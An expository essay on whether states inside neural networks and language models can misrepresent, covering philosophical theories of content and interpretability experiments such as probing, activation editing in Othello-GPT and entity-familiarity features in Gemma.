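| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.36 | 1.15 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.15 | 0 |

In the top row, the quick estimate exactly matches a bad model, so the system makes no error by its own standard but is badly wrong about the field. In the bottom row, the model is right and the quick estimate differs from it. In the middle row, the quick estimate gives exactly the right odds, but both measures still indicate misrepresentation, because the objective measure compares the facts with the generative model rather than with the quick estimate.

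The system can reduce the internal measure without working out p. Kiefer and Hohwy use the identity

ln p(e) = KL(q‖p) + L, where L = Σ q(h) ln(p(e,h)/q(h))

Here p(e) is the total probability the model assigns to the evidence, 0.6 in our example, and p(e,h) stands for the products 0.54 and 0.06. In the middle row, −0.51 = 1.36 − 1.87. The left side is fixed once the outline has appeared, so any change to q that raises L lowers the divergence by the same amount. The system needs only its own estimate and model to calculate L.

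The external measure is harder to obtain, since someone has to find out what c is. Kiefer and Hohwy argue that the internal measure will very likely track the external one over time, because the world supplies the input the model has to predict. This is plausible for a system that keeps learning, like the camera network at sunrise, but a frozen network would stay in the top row.

The measure also works better for averages than for single occasions. Suppose the animal in the field tonight is a cow. If we apply the objective measure to this occasion alone, the true probability of *horse* is zero, and the divergence is infinite whether the model gave *horse* a probability of 90 per cent or one in a million. Kiefer and Hohwy intend their measures to capture average misrepresentation, and they say that a system can also go wrong on a single occasion by selecting a false hypothesis. This is the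 kind of error we wanted to find in the horse unit, but we must already know the hypothesis's content to call it false.

In *Enactivism and predictive processing*, Kirchhoff and Robertson (2024) raise the related objection that the divergence measures information and isn't a sufficient measure of representational content. The table supports them, because every number in it would be the same if the two hypotheses were rain and sunshine. The divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, but something else has to establish what they are probabilities of.

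Kiefer and Hohwy think that shared structure fixes what a state represents, and their treatment of the disjunction problem shows how. A system with only a *dog-or-sheep* hypothesis does as well on a blurry sheep as one that can tell the animals apart. But Kiefer and Hohwy assume that the system with the combined hypothesis will describe both species with a single bell curve. If most dogs in a district weigh about 20 kilograms and most sheep about 70, the curve peaks near 45, a weight that hardly any of the animals have. The system's predictions will suffer in the long run, so although a sheep is a dog or a sheep, classifying it that way misrepresents the world as simpler than it is.

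This is an original answer to the redescription problem, because the broader content brings errors of its own. Its drawback, which Kiefer and Hohwy accept, is that misrepresenting something no longer differs deeply from being ignorant of it. A network that has never distinguished dogs from sheep then counts as wrong even when it makes no mistake about any particular sheep. The answer also depends on the bell curve, because a system that allowed its *dog-or-sheep* hypothesis to have two peaks could predict the weights accurately.

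### A structure that matches too much

The standard objection to structural theories is that a structure matches many things. The robot's two heading units show that this is a serious problem even when the match is perfect. If we pair each state with the heading 90 degrees clockwise of the one we had in mind, the distances between states still match the distances between headings, because we have only turned the circle. So if the match made a certain state represent north, it would also make that state represent east, south and west. A robot whose every heading was 90 degrees out would steer in the wrong direction even though its internal structure was flawless.

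Millikan argues that the problem is general. To say that one physical object is isomorphic to another, we have to choose which of its parts and which relations among them to count, and there are indefinitely many ways to choose. The grid in Cummins's chess program could represent any chess position, given a suitable reading. To settle which position it represents, we also need a projection rule, which specifies which part of the representation stands for which part of the target.

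She takes the rule from the representation's consumer, as her own theory does. Honeybees dance to tell other bees where nectar is, and turning the dance by 20 degrees turns the indicated direction by 20 degrees. A single dance has little internal structure and gets its meaning from the system of possible dances and from how other bees are designed to respond to them. In the robot, the consumer is the layer that controls the wheels. If that layer treats a certain pair of activations as north, that fixes the rule, and we can say that the robot is off by 90 degrees.

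Cummins leaves out the consumer. Millikan finds it peculiar that an upside-down representation could then count as correct even if the system broke down when using it. She also thinks forced errors make sense only relative to a scheme the system is designed to use. The robot with one heading unit supports her view. Suppose a later layer compares headings by wrapping around the end of the scale, so that it treats 0.97 and 0.03 as close together. The unit's activations, read this way, form a circle, and the error disappears even though the unit hasn't changed.

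### Correspondence in language models

Interpretability researchers often find structural correspondences in language models. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) examines whether these can give a model's states content about the world. In one of its examples, Abdou and colleagues compared the activations for colour words such as "violet" and "turquoise" with a standard coordinate system for perceived colour. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest but statistically significant.

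Williams argues that a match alone is not enough to establish representation. The match might be a coincidence, or the activations might match how people use colour words and resemble the colours only because that usage does. He therefore requires that the model exploit the correspondence, and divides this requirement into two parts.

One part is that later processing must be sensitive to the relations among the states. Neurons differ slightly in hue, and someone could probably find a way to map their hues onto something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those hues. For language models, Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions about capital cities. In certain layers, the models turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular list of numbers to the activations. When the researchers added the same list while a model was processing "China",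 the model moved towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so the mechanism isn't fully understood, but Williams takes the result as a hint that relations between activations can affect a model's answers.

The match must also help to explain why the system succeeds. A frog's brain might be sensitive to distances within it that happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but the asteroids have nothing to do with how the frog catches flies. This requirement is harder to meet for a language model whose inputs and outputs are all text, because it is unclear whether the model has any task involving the world that it could succeed at.

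Williams illustrates the problem by supposing that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it. If a model still answers "Warsaw", that answer and any inner state that pairs Poland with Warsaw are wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write.

In this paper Williams decides between the tasks by looking at how the model was trained. Training on next-word prediction rewards probable text, whether or not it is true. Many developers then train the model on people's ratings of its answers, and if the raters prefer true answers, truth becomes part of what training has stabilised. But raters can reward only what seems true to them. A rater who hasn't heard about Kraków will mark "Warsaw" as correct, just as the annotators in an earlier example labelled cows in the dark as horses.

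Even a model that has learned only to predict text might represent the world in order to do so. Williams proposes an experiment to test this. A researcher would adjust the activations in some layer to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and separately adjust them to match the pairs of words that most often occur together. These pairs sometimes differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". If the first adjustment improved performance more, the model would be using a correspondence between its activations and the world. Performance would have to be measured by how probable the model's text is if it was trained only on text, and by how true its answers are if it was trained on ratings that favour truth.

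Chen and colleagues (2023) carried out part of such an experiment. They used probes to find directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude. Pushing the activations for a city away from its true coordinates made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them towards the true coordinates helped only slightly. Williams points out that the researchers scored answers by whether they were true, although both models had learned only to predict text, and that they didn't test the rival correspondence with word statistics. The results suggest that the models use these directions, but they don't show whether the directions represent places or patterns in writing about places.

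### Whether purpose comes back in

Cummins's structural theory still relies on what a state is for to explain error, which structural theories had seemed to avoid. He says that the notion of a target is "essentially a functional notion". In the chess program, the grid's target is the position after the moves because the look-ahead routine's function is to represent that position. Millikan concludes that Cummins's theory combines isomorphism and purpose, as hers does, and that many of the differences between the two theories are verbal.

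We could try to fix the target by causation instead. When the camera network looks at a cow, the target could be whatever animal caused the image. This works for perception but not for planning. The position after the moves hasn't occurred and may never occur, so it can't have caused the program to build its grid. Kiefer and Hohwy also need something to compare a model with, since a model that represented only the world it matched could never be wrong. They add that this target could come from a fictional description instead of the actual world. The model's structure doesn't determine which of these is the target.

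Purpose is therefore still needed to choose the target and, on Millikan's view, the projection rule as well. Structure still helps explain why a system succeeds or fails. Cummins argues that a rat's inner map of a maze is useful because it matches the maze, and that a theory which explains the match by the usefulness has the order backwards. Similarly, we can know that the robot's units are for representing its heading, and how they control the wheels, without knowing that they are 30 degrees off. That error explains why the robot missed the gate.

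The horse unit has too little structure for this kind of explanation. If we record only whether it fires, it has two states, which we could pair with almost any division of animals into two groups. A structural theory would have to consider the whole middle layer, where similar photographs produce similar patterns of activation. If the pattern for a cow at night lies among the patterns for horses, it is in the wrong place if the layer represents species, but not if the layer represents outlines.

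Williams's experiment would help here. A researcher could adjust the layer to match species more closely, then do the same for outlines, and see which change improved the farmer's count more. If it was the first, the match with species would be the better candidate for content, and the cow at night would be misplaced. The neighbour who warns drivers about large animals might find that neither adjustment made any difference.

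## The view that nothing inside a network misrepresents

Each theory so far ties content to some fact that could make a firing at a cow an error, but each requires a disputable choice to determine whether it is one. Some philosophers think this is because states inside a brain or a network never misrepresent anything, or do so only relative to an explanation that someone has chosen to give.

Many scientists also seem reluctant to say that part of a brain misrepresents something. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) reports a survey that 736 researchers completed. One scenario described a brain area that responds to faces and, on one occasion, to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were on average unwilling to say that the area had misrepresented the house, although a large majority of them agreed that cognition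 involves representations. Philosophers were less unwilling. In a discussion published as *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Machery suggests that neuroscientists don't distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke, which can't be false. But a single response to a house might just be noise, so someone could decline to call it a misrepresentation and still think that other brain states misrepresent things.

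### Representation as information

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort scientists' uses of the word "representation" into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, meaning anything it statistically depends on. This usage is common in machine learning, where researchers call a middle layer's activations a representation of the input. By the same standard, your heart rate represents how excited you are.

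Baker and colleagues use inverting glasses to show what this sense leaves out. Suppose a cup is equally often on the left and on the right, and that a person's visual system goes into state L when it is on the left and state R when it is on the right. A standard measure of the information that the state *r* carries about the location *x* is

I = Σ p(x,r) log₂( p(x,r) / (p(x)p(r)) )

Two combinations of location and state each occur half the time, and the other two never occur, so the total is 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. If the person puts on prism glasses that swap left and right, state L occurs when the cup is on the right, and R when it is on the left. Two combinations still occur half the time each, so the total is still 1 bit. But the person now reaches left for a cup on the right, at least until they get used to the glasses.

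Level 1 gives no basis for the natural explanation that the person missed the cup because their visual system misrepresented its location. The measure depends only on how well the visual system's state predicts the location, and anyone who knew about the glasses could predict it perfectly from that state. The same applies to a robot with its camera mounted upside down.

At Level 1, calling a state wrong can mean at most that it carried less information than it might have. The horse unit carries less information about species than a unit that fired only at horses would, but that doesn't make its state false. Level 1 also doesn't determine what a state is about. Baker and colleagues mention cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, all at once.

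Someone who uses "representation" only in this sense has chosen not to talk about misrepresentation, but hasn't shown that there is none. They may just be cautious. Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference, and some said they thought about representation at a higher level than they published at, while nobody said the reverse. Fallon, Ryan and Krakauer (2023), in *What are we talking about?*, complain that when researchers find responses in a network that resemble those in a primate's brain, it is unclear what calling them representations adds. The label may mean only that information relevant to the task is somewhere in the network.

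### What use adds

At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a format the system could use. Suppose electric sockets, which can look like faces, activate a brain area exactly as faces do. At Level 1, the area correctly represents *face or socket*, which is the disjunction problem again. If we assume the area's task is to identify other people, its response to a socket is an error.

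Format can also allow error. Researchers often assume that the next stage of processing can only add up activations, each with a fixed weight, and compare the total with a threshold. If the patterns for faces and sockets differ in a way that such a stage can't fully detect, it will classify some sockets as faces. Baker and colleagues say that we may consider these errors misrepresentations too.

The researcher assumes both the task and the reader, and Baker and colleagues accept that Level 2 offers no way to settle disputes over which task or reader is right. Level 2 also includes information that the system could use but never does.

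Level 3 requires the state to affect what the system does. If a robot's hand closes on empty air, we look for the state that had the effect it would have had if an object had been there. This points to the state behind a particular mistake, which someone repairing the robot needs to know. Baker and colleagues suggest a second diagnosis, which they call misuse. The visual states of the person in the glasses still contain all the information needed to find the cup, so we could locate the fault in how the arm's movements depend on those states. The person could correct the reach either by taking off the glasses or by learning to reach the other way.

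However, we can know that a state drives behaviour without knowing its content. Decades ago, experimenters found the part of the frog's brain that drives its snap, but there is still disagreement about whether its state means *frog food* or *small moving object*. A sceptic could therefore accept every causal finding at Level 3 and still deny that the frog's state is ever false.

### Perlman's argument

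The philosopher Mark Perlman took the sceptical side in his dissertation, *Conceptual Flux* (1994), and later in a book with the same main title. He argues as follows:

1. Almost all naturalistic theories, which try to explain content without presupposing meaning, base a representation's content on its use.
2. If every use helps to fix the content, no use can be a misuse.
3. To allow for error, a theory must therefore exclude some uses from fixing the content, so that these can be the mistakes.
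4. Every proposed way of excluding them is either inconsistent, or arbitrary and question-begging.

Perlman adds that the few theories that allow for error rely on a non-naturalistic source of meaning. He concludes that no naturalistic theory of content is compatible with misrepresentation.

According to a description of his book, Perlman accepts this conclusion reluctantly. He argues that when people seem to correct a mistake, they are replacing one concept with another. For example, Buckner thought his daughter was wrong to call a tiger a "big kitty". On Perlman's view, her old concept covered tigers, and she later replaced it with one that doesn't.

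Suppose engineers retrain the animal network with correctly labelled photographs of cows at night. Before retraining, the horse unit fired at 380 of the 400 horses and at 85 cows. Now it fires at 390 horses and 6 cows. We would normally say that retraining had reduced its errors from 105 to 16. On Perlman's view, it made no errors before or after, because its concept at each stage covered the cows it fired at. On this view, calling the earlier state wrong can mean only that the network has since replaced the concept with a more useful one.

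Perlman judges concepts by how well they help us get around in the world, and he thinks social pressure also leads us to adopt other people's concepts. The annotators' labels have a similar effect on the network, since responses that conflict with them raise the loss. But retraining involves many small changes to the weights, so the unit may go through thousands of concepts on the way. Perlman could accept this, because he thinks slightly different concepts can be similar enough for the purpose at hand. Damage is more awkward for him, because if a faulty chip makes the unit fire at tractors, the unit has again acquired a new concept, and only the concept's uselessness distinguishes the damage from learning.

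The fourth step in the argument is the weakest. In the first of the three training histories, firing at horses lowered the loss and firing at cows raised it, and training kept the unit because of the horses. This difference between the two groups of firings is real, and nobody invented it to get the answer *horse*. Perlman could reply that a teleosemanticist still has to explain why lowering the loss should matter to meaning, and that the history doesn't decide between *horse* and *horse's outline*. Both points are true, but content can be partly unsettled and still make some firings wrong, as Bergman's defence of indeterminacy showed.

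The first step also leaves out Cummins, who bases content on structure and thinks that use theories can't explain certain errors. Perlman might still object to how Cummins identifies a representation's target, since that depends on function.

Judging states only by their usefulness also overlooks errors that are useful. Cummins's field mouse may do well to treat many crows as hawks, but its alarms at crows are still false. Perlman can say that these alarms are useful, but cannot say what is wrong with them.

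### Content as a gloss

In *How to think about mental content*, the philosopher Frances Egan (2013) keeps the word "misrepresentation" but makes it depend on what someone is trying to explain. One of her examples is a filter in David Marr's theory of vision. The filter takes in the light intensity at each point of the retinal image and calculates how the intensity changes across the image. It would perform the same calculation in an auditory system. Egan says the filter's inputs and outputs have mathematical content, meaning they represent the numbers in the calculation.

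A theorist who wants to explain how we see objects will add that certain states represent edges. Egan calls this a gloss, an informal description that connects the calculation with the ability the theorist wants to explain. In dim light, a shadow may produce the state that an edge normally produces. The system has then misrepresented a shadow as an edge, relative to the task of seeing what is where, although it has performed the same calculation as always.

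To show how much the gloss depends on its audience, Egan imagines a visual device called Visua, whose states track edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical device tracks shadows, which helps the creatures there see. Someone writing a textbook for both planets could say that the device represents "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows. Readers on Earth would find this textbook harder to use, but nothing about the device makes *edgedow* a worse content than *edge*. With *edgedow* as the content, a state that responds to a shadow is no longer wrong, so Egan in effect treats the disjunction problem as a choice of vocabulary.

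According to Egan, Noam Chomsky goes further and holds that talk of error and misrepresentation reflects our own interests and has no significant place in a science of the mind. She agrees that such talk is a gloss on the theory and not part of the theory proper, but thinks scientists need it to show that their theory explains what they wanted to explain. In her Brains Blog precis of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, she says the gloss lets us count some runs of a purely causal process as accurate and others as mistakes.

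When the version of the horse unit that also uses manes fires in response to a cow at night, it calculates correctly, because the outline signal alone takes its total above the threshold. It would miscalculate if a faulty chip stopped it from firing. Without such a fault, "the unit was wrong" means that its normal calculation didn't help the network count horses that time.

Egan's view resembles Williams's, except that the relevant purposes are those of the person explaining the network rather than those of the people who build or use it. A researcher who wants to know how the unit selects animals could give it the content *outline* and find no mistake, even while the farmer relies on it to count horses.

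A reader of the summary objected that Egan can't keep interpretation out of the theory, because to look for a "prey-catching mechanism" in a frog, we must already have interpreted what the frog is doing. Egan replied that scientists describe the ability in such terms but need not use them to explain it. The reply works for the horse unit, since we can describe its weights without mentioning horses. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that Egan can be both a realist about the states and a pragmatist about their contents. They think her position may collapse into a more thorough pragmatism like Rosa Cao's.

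Cao, a neuroscientist turned philosopher, observes that we can describe brains and behaviour in purely physical terms. In the slides for her talk, *What are representations for?* (2022), she asks why we would then need representations. The concept might connect facts about wiring with facts about behaviour, or it might be shorthand for long combinations of physical states. On her pragmatist view, a representation must meet two conditions. Researchers must be able to pick out the state repeatedly with some probe, and when they change it, the effects must fit the role they have given it. The second condition prevents them from labelling units arbitrarily.

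On this view, "the horse state was wrong" means that the network's horse state occurred in response to something other than a horse. The "horse state" here is a state that researchers can find and manipulate as such. Whether the statement is worth making depends on what the researchers are trying to explain.

### Whether a causal story is enough

Suppose the farmer asks why the network counted last night's cow as a horse and how to prevent that from happening again. An answer at Level 1 won't help, because the amount of information in the unit's firing doesn't determine what the later layers do with it.

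Perlman's account of the unit's content doesn't explain why the unit fired either. If the concept covers whatever makes the unit fire, then saying that it fired because the cow fell under its concept only repeats that it fired. To explain the firing, he would have to cite its causes.

We have a good causal explanation of why the network called a cow a horse. The cow's outline produced a total of 1, which is above the threshold of 0.8, so the unit fired, and the final layer turned the firing into the word "horse". Raising the threshold to 1.2 would stop the unit from firing for such cows but not for horses, whose total is 1.5. We can also predict that the unit would fire for a cardboard horse without a mane, which we couldn't have worked out from the fact that it mistook a cow for a horse. Egan can accept all of this, because in her view the calculation and some facts about the surroundings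 explain what a device does, and they let us predict what it will do even where it fails badly.

Raising the threshold to 1.6 would also stop the unit from responding to cows, but it would stop it from responding to horses too. The causal explanation predicts both results equally well, and it gives no basis for calling one a repair and the other damage. We need a standard for that, but we could apply it to the output alone, since the farmer only wants the right number. Someone who denies that inner states can be wrong could still talk about wrong counts, their causes and the changes that would prevent them.

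A complete causal account of a large network would cover billions of weights and would be too long to use. Brains Blog's *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) describes talk of representation as a simplifying strategy that lets neuroscientists focus on the causal dependencies that matter most. This is useful, but we can simplify without mentioning content. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) bases its account of computation on causal abstraction, in which a simple causal model stands in for a complicated system. The simple model might have a single on-or-off variable in place of thousands of activations. It is a good model if switching the variable has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. The outcome of this test is the same whether we name the variable "horse" or "variable 7".

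Heemskerk, in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, defends the explanatory role of content against Egan. The best case for content may be its usefulness before anyone knows the mechanism. Suppose engineers know only that the unit fires at horses and at some cows in the dark. If they think it represents horses and is wrong about the cows, they have a reason to look for a feature that separates the two animals, such as manes, and to check whether the unit could use it more. If they think it represents outlines, they have no reason to change the unit and will look for the fault in the later layers. The engineers would have looked for a fault because of the wrong counts alone, but they wouldn't have known where to start.

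Richmond (2024), in *What is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, thinks philosophers should ask what the notion of representation enables scientists to do before asking what representation is. For the horse unit, talk of error mainly helps an engineer choose what to check. She could record each time the unit fires with no horse in view without calling any of those firings an error. But she would first have to decide to check for horses, rather than for outlines or large animals, and she would find no reason for choosing horses in the weights alone.

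## Whether correcting a state corrects the output

An engineer checking the horse unit for horses can count its false alarms, and she can also test whether its errors cause errors in the output. Suppose she thinks the unit was wrong about last night's cow, and that this made the farmer's count wrong. Then correcting the unit while the network runs should correct the count. If it doesn't, that is evidence against her explanation. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, develops this idea into a general test for misrepresentation in language models. If the test works, saying that a state was wrong makes an empirical claim, which an experiment can count against.

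### When activations represent a property

Harding divides the network at the activation she wants to study. The earlier layers produce it, and the later layers, the downstream system, turn it into an output. The network also has a task, with some measure of how good each output is. On her account, the activations represent a property of the inputs, such as whether a word is a noun, if they meet three criteria:

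- they carry information about the property;
- the network uses this information to perform its task;
- an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She offers these as building blocks that philosophers with different theories of content can share, and doesn't claim they make up a complete theory.

A successful probe is enough for the first criterion. To check whether the model uses the information, a researcher edits an activation so that probes become less certain about the property, and sees whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent probability and "are" at 1 per cent. An edit that removes the information that the subject is singular should bring both closer to 50 per cent. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the edit has changed something about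 tense, and the model still treats the subject as singular.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) applies a similar standard to sums. If part of a network produces only the hundreds digit, editing that part should favour the answer in which only the hundreds digit has changed. If the tens digit changes too, the researchers have misidentified what the part does.

The third criterion separates a false state from a missing one. In a misrepresentation, the activations generally carry the information, but on a particular input the later layers process the activation as if it meant something untrue.

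### The correction test

We know exactly what the later layers do with the activations they receive, but this doesn't tell us what the activations represent for those layers. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. A suitable probe must predict the property well and be a plausible model of how the later layers could read that property from the activations. For example, a researcher might accept only linear probes, which work from weighted sums of the activations, and reject any probe larger than necessary.

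Let h be the original activation and h′ the edited one. Let p be the true distribution over the possible labels, and g(h) the probabilities that a probe g reads from h. An edit corrects the state if it meets two conditions, which use the same divergence as Kiefer and Hohwy's measure:

KL(p‖g(h′)) < KL(p‖g(h)) for every suitable probe g of the property

KL(k(h)‖k(h′)) ≈ 0 for every suitable probe k of any other property

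The first condition is that the edit moves every suitable probe's reading closer to the truth. The second is that it hardly changes the readings of other properties. If an edit meets both conditions and improves the output in an expected way, the original activation misrepresented the property.

Researchers can find such an edit by using gradient descent to change the activation instead of the weights. Each small step brings the probe's reading closer to the true label. Harding suggests adding a penalty for changes in the readings of other properties. Because the researcher must already know the true label, they can use this method to diagnose a mistake, but it can't on its own fix the network for unlabelled inputs.

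### A noun mistaken for a verb

Harding's example uses BERT, a language model from 2018, further trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that one of its states represents "waltzes" as a verb. The true label is *noun* with probability 1, so the divergence is −ln of the probability that the probe gives to *noun*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the edit raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.8. The divergence falls from 2.30 to 0.22 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so this probe meets the first condition. If a second suitable probe's probability for *noun* fell from 0.1 to 0.05, its divergence would rise to 3.00 and the edit would fail.

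The researcher also has to check that the edit leaves other properties unchanged, such as the tense of "danced". If a probe's probability for *past* goes from 0.95 to 0.94, the divergence between the two readings is about 0.001, which is close enough to zero. If it drops to 0.4, the divergence is 0.70. The edit has then also changed how the state represents "danced", and that change could be the cause of any improvement.

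Next, the researcher looks at BERT's judgement. It is also useful to try a random edit of the same size, and to push "waltzes" towards *noun* in "John waltzes across the room", where it is a verb. BERT should then judge that sentence less grammatical. The table gives four possible results, again with invented numbers for the probability that BERT assigns to "grammatical".

| Result | "John danced waltzes…", pushed towards *noun* | Same sentence, random edit | "John waltzes…", pushed towards *noun* |
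|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 → 0.75 | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.95 → 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.95 → 0.94 |
| C | 0.30 → 0.75 | 0.30 → 0.74 | 0.95 → 0.60 |
| D | 0.30 → 0.75 | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.95 → 0.99 |

Only result A supports the diagnosis. In B, correcting the state made no difference, so either BERT's mistake has another cause or some other part of the network compensated for the edit. In C, any disturbance of that size would have changed the judgement. In D, the edit pushes BERT towards "grammatical" whether or not "waltzes" is a noun.

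The extra checks matter because the task has only two answers. An edit that reversed all of BERT's judgements would correct every mistake, so it would score perfectly if tested only on mistakes.

Someone who thinks the state represents *noun* can predict that the same push will help the first sentence and harm the second. Sceptics about content could accept result A and describe it causally, as a change to "variable 7" that altered the output, but they would have to test each sentence to find out which way to push the variable.

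### A false board in Othello

The best-known experiment of this kind reverses Harding's test by making a correct state false. In the board game Othello, players place discs on a 64-square board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves with legal ones, without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

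They then trained a probe for each square to predict from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that these non-linear probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for probes on a network with random weights. The researchers edited the activations to fit a different board, such as one with a single disc flipped. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one.

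Suppose a row in Othello contains one of my discs, then one of yours, then an empty square. I can move to the empty square because that would trap your disc. If an edit to the network's representation of the board turns your disc into mine, the move should become less likely, unless it traps a disc along another line. Moves that don't depend on that disc should be unaffected. A general disturbance of the network would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

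*Agentic Large Language Models* also cautions that a non-linear probe is itself a small network, so the probe may have computed the board from a record of the moves even if the model never did. Later work has largely answered this concern. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that Othello-GPT encodes each disc as *mine* or *yours*, relative to the player whose turn it is, and that adding a simple direction to the activations is enough to control its moves. In a re-analysis, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a linear probe for *mine*, *theirs* or *empty* reached an accuracy of 0.99.

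The change of property matters for Harding's test. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes that linear probes for black and white had error rates above 20 per cent in every layer. A researcher who used only linear probes and tested only for black and white could have concluded that the network had no usable representation of the board, because they had described the information using the wrong property.

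The board state was right until the researchers changed it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes the edits to confirm that the board states have a causal role, and that seems correct. The edits also show that a false board would lead to matching mistakes, but not that Othello-GPT's own illegal moves come from false boards.

To find out, a researcher could collect illegal moves, check whether the board in the activations differs from the real one, and correct it if it does. But with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, 64 probes misread about one square per board on average, so the researcher would have to work out whether a difference came from the network or the probe. The 2023 paper also found hints that the model predicts legal moves in more than one way near the end of a game, so correcting the board might not always help.

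### Familiar names and invented facts

Language models sometimes invent facts about people they have no information about. One explanation is that an inner state wrongly marks the name as familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such states in Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

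In all four categories, one feature fired almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The unknown-name feature fired on "Wilson Brown", a made-up basketball player. Such features also fired more often on titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of the 2B model 100 questions about unknown items. Without any edit, the model declined to answer some of them. When the researchers raised the unknown-name feature, it declined almost all of them. The same edit made it decline a question about a famous player. When they raised the known-name feature instead, the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss.

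The Wilson Brown case resembles the Othello experiment. The model began with a correct state, the researchers made it false, and a false answer followed. The 100 questions come closer to Harding's test, because some of the answers that the edit replaced must have been invented, and declining to answer was better. But the researchers raised the feature on every question, whether or not it had already fired, so the number of refusals can't show whether the edit corrected a wrong state. If the feature had not fired on a made-up name, the model's state was wrong and the edit corrected it. If it had fired and the model had invented an answer anyway, the state was already right and the later layers hadn't given it enough weight.

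The evidence suggests that the feature had the content *unknown name*, rather than being a refusal switch with no content about names. Raising it reduced how much later parts of the network attended to the name when fetching facts about it. It also made the model less likely to say yes when asked whether it was sure it knew a familiar name. The content *unknown name* would explain both effects, which a refusal switch would not explain very well.

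However, the edits were about twice the size of the activations they changed. An edit that large can show that a feature is able to cause an effect without showing that it normally does. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), an audit of the same two features, treats these as separate questions. The more useful experiment for misrepresentation would take answers the model invented without any edit, record the two features, and make the smallest change that corrected them.

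Some invented answers would probably remain after the correction. A model can recognise a famous player and still get his birthplace wrong, in which case the answer is false even though the known-name state is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives some support to this distinction. It separates wrong answers that draw on a model's associations with the subject from those that don't. The second kind produced activations similar to one another, and training a model to decline such questions worked on new ones. Training on the first kind was much less effective, with the model declining only 33 per cent of new cases.

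More than one false state may also lead to the same invention. An informal forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes boosting features specific to Michael Jordan while the model processed the fictional name "Michael Batkin". The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4 to 12.5 per cent, which made it the top prediction. If the boosting produced a false state, its content was closer to *this is Michael Jordan* than to *I know this person*.

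### Two answers to one sum

Mistakes a model makes without interference are better evidence about misrepresentation. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) studied such mistakes in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When adding three-digit numbers, the model got only 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, and in all but one of these the hundreds digit was wrong. The researchers assembled 800 sums, about half of which the model had got wrong, and recorded the activations at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer.

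They trained some probes to read the hundreds digit the model was about to write, and others to read the correct one. In the last layers, the best probes of both kinds were right more than 90 per cent of the time. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so a probe that copied the model's digit would have found the correct one only about half the time. A probe that is right 90 per cent of the time overall must find the correct digit in at least 80 per cent of the errors.

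The probe might have done the addition itself. To check, Sun and colleagues trained probes on an early layer, and these could read the digits of the two numbers with accuracies between 88 and 100 per cent. If the probes were adding the numbers, they should have found the total there too, but they found it reliably only in much later layers. The researchers think the probes more plausibly refine "partial, noisy information" about the right answer than read a clean copy of it. The later layers may nearly complete the sum, so that a small probe can finish it.

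It is unclear whether a wrong state drove the output or the later layers failed to use a correct one. In ordinary use, the model is right about 99 per cent of the time, so the digit it is about to write is almost always the correct digit. A probe for either would therefore predict the correct digit well, and the two probes would disagree only on the model's errors. Harding's test depends on which probe reads the activation the way the later layers do, and we can't determine that from the probes' accuracy.

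A researcher could change the trace of the model's own digit to the correct value and leave the trace of the correct digit alone. If the answer improved, the state behind the output had misrepresented the sum. She could instead strengthen the trace of the correct digit without changing the trace of the model's own. If that improved the answer, the network had useful information that normally had too little effect on the output.

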